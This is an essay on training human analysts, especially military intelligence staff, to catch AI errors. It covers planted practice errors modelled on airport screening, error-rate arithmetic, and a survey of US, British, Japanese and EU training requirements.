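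An experiment modelled on medical screening was less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of using the same amount of labour. In double reading, two people searched every image. In the other method, one person searched every image and spent the time saved on extra images with planted targets. The participants were young volunteers, not radiologists. With more realistic images, planting targets increased both the tumours found and the false alarms, so people were about equally good at telling tumours from harmless shapes under either method. In the simpler version, people took 22.8 seconds to clear an image when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

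### Where airport planting goes wrong

Some planted threat images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport's system. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the threat sat at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or was somewhere no attacker would have put it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of planted threats on average, but they would probably detect fewer real ones, which somebody has tried to hide. Screeners could also learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons.

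The system can also stop without attracting much notice. The planting software was incompatible with some new X-ray machines at US airports, so officials switched it off for an extended period. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its data, and did not analyse the results nationally. It accepted GAO's recommendations to do both.

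The TSA had a different problem with undercover tests, in which people carry forbidden items through a checkpoint. Screeners did worse when an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports than when local staff ran them. The TSA suspected that screeners had often recognised the local testers.

### The arithmetic for an AI tool

Suppose an analyst reads 40 outputs a day for 250 working days, or 10,000 a year. If one output in 10,000 is seriously wrong, the analyst will meet an average of one serious error a year. The chance of meeting none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In a cell of 20 analysts on one-year tours, about seven would leave without having had a serious error to catch.

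Planting errors changes this considerably. The table assumes that each output takes 12 minutes to read, based on 40 outputs per eight-hour shift.

| Planted errors | Practice cases a year | Share of outputs seriously wrong | Extra reading a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01% | None |
| 1 per 200 outputs | 50 | 0.5% | 10 hours |
| 1 per 100 outputs | 100 | 1% | 20 hours |
| 1 per 20 outputs | 500 | 4.8% | 100 hours |

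Planting one error per 200 outputs gives an analyst about one practice case a week and takes ten hours' work a year. That may be enough to keep a skill fresh but not to change how often the analyst expects errors. In Becker's fourth experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. At one in 200, errors would still be rarer than the tools were in Wolfe's experiment when volunteers missed 30% of them.

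Wolfe and colleagues later tried bursts of frequent targets. People screened 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained one. They received feedback only in those blocks. They missed rare targets no more often than common ones, though they raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images, which is about as many items as this analyst reads in a day. A burst might therefore suit the start of an important shift, with single planted errors spread through the rest of the year.

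### When a better tool has worse checkers

Improving the tool makes errors rarer, so its users get less practice at catching them and expect fewer. Developers may also fix the obvious errors and leave the ones that are hard to see.

If analysts catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves, that drop can cancel out the improvement. Suppose a tool makes ten serious errors a year and the analyst catches 80% of them, so two get through. Developers then halve the errors to five, but the analyst now catches only half, so an average of 2.5 get through. More generally, more errors get through whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of errors falls.

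A more accurate AI system usually still leaves fewer errors uncaught, even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. At the miss rates in Wolfe's 2005 experiment, people searching 1,000 images for tools would miss 35 when half the images contained one, and three when 1% did. They were about four times as likely to miss each tool in the second case, but there were only 10 to find instead of 500. Managers should therefore welcome a more accurate system without assuming that reviewers will still catch the same share of its errors.

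### Planting errors in an analyst's work

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether people notice, and works through the risks and benefits for healthcare, but does not report a trial. Physicians in Qazi's experiments did encounter deliberate AI errors, but in written test cases rather than with their own patients. The evidence for planting AI errors in daily work therefore comes mostly from luggage searches and laboratory search tasks.

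Planted errors would need stronger containment in intelligence work than in an airport. An artificial gun stays on one screen, but a false sentence can spread, as the report on the Chinese ship did. If a planted error reached a commander, it could cause the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent. The software should therefore stop anyone from copying or forwarding a planted output, or feeding it to another tool. As soon as the analyst accepts or rejects the output, and before it can enter a report, the software should reveal that it was planted and show the correct version. Software can't stop an analyst from mentioning a planted finding to a colleague on the phone, so supervisors should base planted errors on old events whose outcome is known, and stop planting them during a crisis.

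With 50 planted errors for every real one, analysts could reasonably assume that any error they spot is a drill. The rule should be to treat it as real unless the software immediately identifies it as planted.

Planted errors have to resemble the current tool's actual errors, because Becker's students did not improve at finding a letter that nobody had planted. If a unit plants only invented cargo, its analysts will probably not get better at noticing a ten-year-old photograph. The unit's up-to-date error log is the natural source for planted errors. For an image detector, these should include both false markings and objects with the detector's marking removed.

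*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that when tools carry out long tasks by themselves, reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors, and that people need to supervise the work while it is under way. A mistake planted in the final report would not test whether anyone was watching the earlier steps.

Analysts will learn to recognise planted errors if the outputs containing them differ from ordinary ones in some irrelevant way, such as a source link that does not open. One way to check for this is to prepare some correct outputs by the same process and mix them in. If analysts reject these more often than ordinary correct outputs, they are probably reacting to traces of the preparation.

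### Using the scores

A monthly pass mark like the TSA's would be unfair if one output in 200 contained a planted error, because each analyst would see only about four planted errors a month. An analyst who catches 80% of them in the long run would catch two or fewer out of four in about 18% of months. A rule that required three would send this fairly good analyst for retraining about twice a year.

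Pooled scores are more informative. A cell of 20 would produce 1,000 results a year, enough to compare analysts in their first three months with those in their ninth month. This would be a practical way to measure how long analysts take to become proficient. Pooled scores would also show whether catch rates fall after a software update or when several experienced people leave at once.

Someone has to keep the library of planted errors current and choose when to use them. A permanent specialist outside the unit could do this for several units. The TSA's undercover tests suggest that it should not be a colleague from the same office, because analysts may learn to recognize that person's habits.

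## What governments now require of staff who use AI

Many airports take screeners off duty if they miss too many planted threats. The US military does not appear to have set a comparable standard for people who use its general-purpose AI tools. By May 2026, about 1.5 million of its three million personnel were using AI, up from about 80,000 a year earlier, according to Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael (*Smarter Tools, Smarter Force*, National Guard Magazine, 2026).

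Most official training for staff who use AI covers how to use a tool, such as how to write a prompt and which tasks it can speed up. A course in failure modes covers when the tool's output is likely to be wrong and how to check it. It takes longer to prepare because somebody first has to test the tool on the organisation's own work.

### Courses for GenAI.mil users and Marines

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its general-purpose AI service, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told nearly all employees to use it, including people who may never have tried such a model. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* authorised immediate use by all Marines, civilians and contractors with government equipment.

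The Department of War (the Pentagon) offered free training to "build confidence in using AI". That suits staff who are nervous about new software, but not analysts who already believe fluent answers. Major Christopher Clark told a MeriTalk event in July 2026 that training was "driving the adoption" of AI. He also wanted staff to understand how the technology works, which could include how it fails.

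The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to finish an online course of about 45 minutes by 31 December 2026. New Marines have 12 months after their entry-level training to finish it. The order mentions no test, and Marines take the course only once. The Corps hopes they will leave with "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools".

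A spokesman told Task & Purpose (2026) that the course covers how AI can improve decisions and includes interviews with practitioners. Part of the 45-minute course may deal with AI errors, but neither the order nor the spokesman mentioned practice in catching them. For such practice, the Corps could use an experiment from a few years ago in which Marines got past an AI security camera by turning somersaults, walking behind a tree and crouching under a cardboard box.

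Under the current order, a Marine who takes the course in 2027 could serve another 20 years without repeating it. The Marine Corps now requires its other non-core training every two years instead of every year. It plans intermediate and advanced AI courses for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The National Guard leaves AI training to the states. Lieutenant Colonel Kelly Ihme, the senior intelligence officer of the Pennsylvania Air National Guard, teaches beginners that AI tools are "really, really good predictive math" and tells them to "trust but verify". Ihme uses AI only for subjects she already knows well. This practice remains useful when the model changes, because an expert can check the new model's answers too.

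One of Ihme's students, Captain Andrew Ward, summarises personnel files with GenAI.mil. Reviewing 20 files used to take three hours, and the tool summarises them in about five minutes. If Ward spent two minutes checking each summary against its file, the whole job would take 45 minutes and still save more than two hours. A course could teach staff to allow time for checking, because a manager who expects the job to take five minutes leaves none.

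The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose analysts read satellite images, introduced a more specialised course in 2024. GEOINT Responsible AI Training, or GREAT, has separate versions for people who build AI and people who use it. This makes sense because a developer can retrain a detector that fails in snow, while an analyst can only switch it off or check its output. But "responsible AI" can mean law and ethics as well as failure modes, so an analyst could learn the privacy rules without learning where a detector goes wrong. The agency does not appear to have published evidence of how the course affects the way analysts check AI outputs.

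### New models within 30 days

In a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to make it possible to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memorandum lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth also asked for plans to hire and develop AI talent, but the memorandum does not establish a course for users.

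*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that onboarding a model within 30 days leaves too little time to learn how it fails. The paper also attributes a one-month mandate to the presidential memorandum of June 2026, but the 30-day aim comes from Hegseth, and the memorandum's published text calls only for "rapid onboarding".

Replacing a model can make a lesson about it obsolete. For example, analysts may have learned that a model miscounts vehicles parked under trees. Its replacement may count them correctly, make the same mistake, or count correctly under trees but miscount in shadow. Analysts cannot tell which from the new model's name or average score.

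Kane and Chaudhry's own article shows how quickly such information goes out of date. It cites a test from early 2025 in which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. An instructor who quoted those figures now would be describing models that newer ones have largely replaced.

General habits, such as opening the original source, remain useful when the model changes. Lessons about a particular model can also stay useful if trainers prepare them quickly. If trainers take P weeks to test a new model and write a lesson, and the organisation replaces its model every R weeks, staff have an up-to-date lesson for (R − P)/R of the time.

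| Time between replacements | Lesson takes 8 weeks | Lesson takes 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 33% | 92% |
| 26 weeks | 69% | 96% |
| 52 weeks | 85% | 98% |

If the organisation replaced its model every eight weeks, the slower trainers would never have a current lesson. To work faster, they could rerun the cases from their error log and rewrite only the parts of the lesson where the results changed. The 30-day aim allows time for this. If trainers ran the cases in the first week after a model's release, they could finish the lesson before staff received the model. Trainers would need early access to the model, and their managers would have to avoid treating the test as an obstacle.

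Offering several models adds to the work. GenAI.mil later added ChatGPT and Grok. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presented this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". A second model can catch some errors, but not those that both models take from the same false web page.

### American orders and defence acts

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". Relevant staff must learn to use AI in line with official guidance and stay literate in its "capabilities, limitations, and implications for national security". The word "limitations" gives trainers a basis for teaching failure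 modes. The memorandum lets the officials who write the curriculum decide how long it is, whether to test staff and whether staff must repeat it.

NSPM-11 also revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, under which agencies were to set standard training requirements for responsible use. It gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies.

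Those civilian rules come closer to a qualification standard. They appear in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, and cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that operators have enough training and assessment to interpret and act on its output. The training should be periodic and specific to the tool and its use. M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, so an official deciding on benefits may have a firmer right to such training than an analyst assessing a missile site.

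Weapons fall under a separate rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The directive may not cover analysts who use a program that only summarises intelligence or suggests targets, because such a program is not itself a weapon.

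Congress has written narrower training clauses. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, gives the Pentagon a year to add AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training. The provision, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), covers only the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of using AI. Staff might therefore learn that an enemy can tamper with a model's training data without learning that a model can also make mistakes, such as misreading a ship's manifest, when nobody has tampered with it.

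Another section requires a security policy for military AI. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists workforce training among the policy's elements. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), however, describes the policy mainly in terms of threats such as data poisoning and unauthorised access.

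The most promising clause for trainers may be one about "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where people can try AI without affecting real operations. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress wants them for training and familiarisation as well as software development, and for staff at every level of technical skill. An instructor could plant errors in a sandbox without any risk that a false report would reach a commander, though the act does not require this kind of exercise.

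### Britain, Japan and the European Union

Dstl's 2023 guide gives British intelligence analysts official advice on working with AI. It explains how people and machines can divide the work, and describes analysts who felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". It recommends designing AI around the way experts make decisions under pressure, by recognising similarities to situations they have met before. Newcomers have fewer such experiences to draw on. The guide is advisory, so analysts do not have to pass a test on it. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy says that the people concerned must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, but it does not specify how they should show this.

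Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy warns of errors and bias and says people must stay involved because AI only assists human judgement. The Air Self-Defense Force has stressed "literacy education", and researchers at the Maritime Self-Defense Force's staff college have called for more personnel well versed in AI. These appear to be aims, with no deadline or course length like those the US Marines have.

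The European Union's AI Act has the broadest training duty. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has required organisations that supply or use AI to do what they can to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy for their roles. Under the European Commission's guidance, employers do not need to issue certificates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the duty from employers to governments. The compromise negotiators reached in May 2026 appears to have left the duty with employers but weakened it, so that they must support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

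The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those used in policing, border control and hiring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and can disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses one to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The May compromise postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

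These requirements don't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a company. From December 2027, a border guard who acts on a high-risk system's output should therefore be trained to oversee it, while training for a military analyst with a similar tool will depend on national rules.

| Requirement | Who must learn | Content | Length | Test | Repetition |
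|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Marine Corps course | All Marines | AI basics and uses | About 45 minutes | None mentioned | None |
| NSPM-11 curriculum | Relevant national security staff | Approved use, capabilities, limitations | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| US defence act, section 1515 | All military and civilian defence staff | AI security threats | Not set | Not set | With cybersecurity training |
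| US civilian rule M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | The particular tool and its use | Not set | Assessment required | Periodic |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff of AI suppliers and users | Literacy suited to the role | Not set | None | Not set |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers of high-risk AI | Competence to oversee | Not set | Not set | Not set |

### Learning on the job

In his memorandum, Hegseth argues for speed, treating military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay can also lead to deaths if a tool would have warned of a civilian near a target, as Maven could have done with the shepherd in the drone video.

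On this view, people learn best by using the tools. Michael told DefenseScoop (2026) that the military was starting with simpler uses and would move to harder ones "as we get more familiar and have the right policies in place". Similarly, Josh Marcuse of Google, which supplies one of the models, said at a workshop in Oklahoma that people do not learn AI "from a slide deck" (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*). The experiments partly support him, since students whose aid failed during practice watched it more closely than those who were only warned.

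But practice teaches people about errors only if they find out about them. One Pennsylvania officer has used AI to plan dinners for foreign dignitaries, and would soon notice if it ordered too little food. An analyst may never learn that a summary was wrong. Someone who spends six months on simple tasks with quick feedback could rightly come to trust AI for those tasks, then extend that trust to intelligence work. The 18th Airborne Corps avoided this problem in its exercises because the organisers knew the right answers.

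Using AI early may also prevent newcomers from learning how to check its outputs. Augier and Porchia's *AI in Military Education* uses the medical term "never-skilling" for failing to develop an essential skill because AI does the work. An experienced imagery analyst who adopts an AI detector already knows what a tank looks like under a camouflage net, but a recruit who has always had the detector may still not know after using it every day for a year.

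### Qualifying people for each tool

An alternative is to require people to qualify on a tool before they act on its output, and to requalify when the tool or their job changes. Kahn and colleagues proposed such a standard, and pilots already have one. They need a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large airliner they fly, and airlines test them regularly.

Aviation also shows how hard it is to decide when a changed tool counts as new. Regulators gave the Boeing 737 MAX the same type rating as earlier 737s, so experienced 737 pilots could move to it after a short computer course that did not cover MCAS, the software involved in both MAX crashes. American regulators later required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX. An AI supplier would have a similar incentive to describe a new model as a minor update if a major one required every user to stop work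 and take a test.

The results of rerunning the old cases would be a better trigger than the version number. If the new model makes the same errors as the old one, users can carry on. If it makes different errors, they could take a short test, judging a series of outputs that includes both old and new errors. Anyone who fails would keep access to the tool but need a colleague to approve any work based on its output.

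Qualifying every user would take a lot of staff time. If the model changed four times a year and each change required a one-hour test, 1.5 million users would spend six million hours a year on tests, equal to the full working time of about 3,400 people at 1,760 hours each. Testing only Maven's 100,000 users would take the working time of about 230 people. It makes sense to start with staff whose mistakes could lead to a strike, and to give those who write award citations only a basic course.

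The Navy has promised to recruit, train and qualify highly skilled data and AI staff. Intelligence officers who don't write code also need to qualify, because they may be the ones who send a false report up the chain of command.

### Certifying the tool before purchase

ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that qualification addresses the problem too late. It describes brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Models are opaque because they learn their rules from data, so even their designers may not be able to explain a particular answer. ARI's example of brittleness is a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would do poorly in Germany or Russia. By the time a crew receives such a system, its makers have chosen the training data and test conditions.

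ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing the gaps in its training data, its known failure modes, the conditions in which it is likely to perform worse, and the uses it is unsuited to.

The history of Patriot supports much of this, since its crews inherited faults that only the developers could fix. But a model card could stay unused in a procurement file, much as the Army never added its Patriot test findings to crew training. The card would help most if trainers had to turn it into lessons.

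A certificate also covers only the version and conditions tested, so it would go out of date when developers retrained a detector for snow. Certifying the software would not have corrected the old database entry at Minab either. ARI's argument therefore does not remove the need for training, and ARI itself says operators need training and time to exercise judgement.

ARI proposes giving a person at least five seconds to intervene before an autonomous lethal engagement. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of a situation and keep improving their understanding until about seven. The rule would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003. The Patriot crew had under ten seconds, so it may already have had five, and ARI would exempt urgent defensive systems anyway.

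Congress has ordered a form of assessment for models the Pentagon uses, but on a much slower schedule than Hegseth's. Basumallik and colleagues note that the assessment framework is due in June 2027 and that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then, a model released in January 2026 and deployed within 30 days could have been in use for nearly two years, or been replaced several times. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by a few dozen specialists might not be assessed at all.

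### Do required courses change what people do?

Nobody appears to have published evidence that any of these courses makes staff better at catching AI errors. The Marine Corps records who has finished its course. Hegseth's memorandum calls for measures of how much people use AI and how it affects their missions. Usage would rise whether training gave people well-founded confidence or made them careless.

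The experiments on AI training do not settle the question, because the trial with physicians trained in AI had no untrained comparison group and the French pupils took their test only two days after the workshop.

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because employers have required courses in it for years and can measure what people do afterwards. In a 2025 study, Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for an email failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Those who had recently taken the mandatory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Many people closed the training page within a minute, so the study is weaker evidence about training that holds their attention. It is still a bad sign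 for the American plan to add AI to mandatory cybersecurity courses.

Dstl found it difficult to measure the effect of AI on analysts because few people in the military are free to take part in controlled tests, and small groups rarely give statistically reliable results.

The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, could produce better evidence. It would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects skills and whether it leads to over-reliance or "miscalibrated confidence in system outputs". Researchers would assess people before they used AI, during routine use and after they lost access to it. A first report would be due a year after enactment and a long-term one within three years.

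The bill focuses on skills that people lose, so researchers would need to add a test of whether staff can tell good outputs from bad. They may also struggle to establish a baseline, because the assessment need not begin until August 2027 and half the workforce already uses AI. New recruits would be the easiest group to measure. They have up to a year to take the Marine course, so the Corps could randomly assign the month in which each recruit takes it, then test everyone halfway through the year on the same mix of correct and faulty outputs. Recruits who had not yet taken the course would be the comparison group, and everyone would still receive the training.
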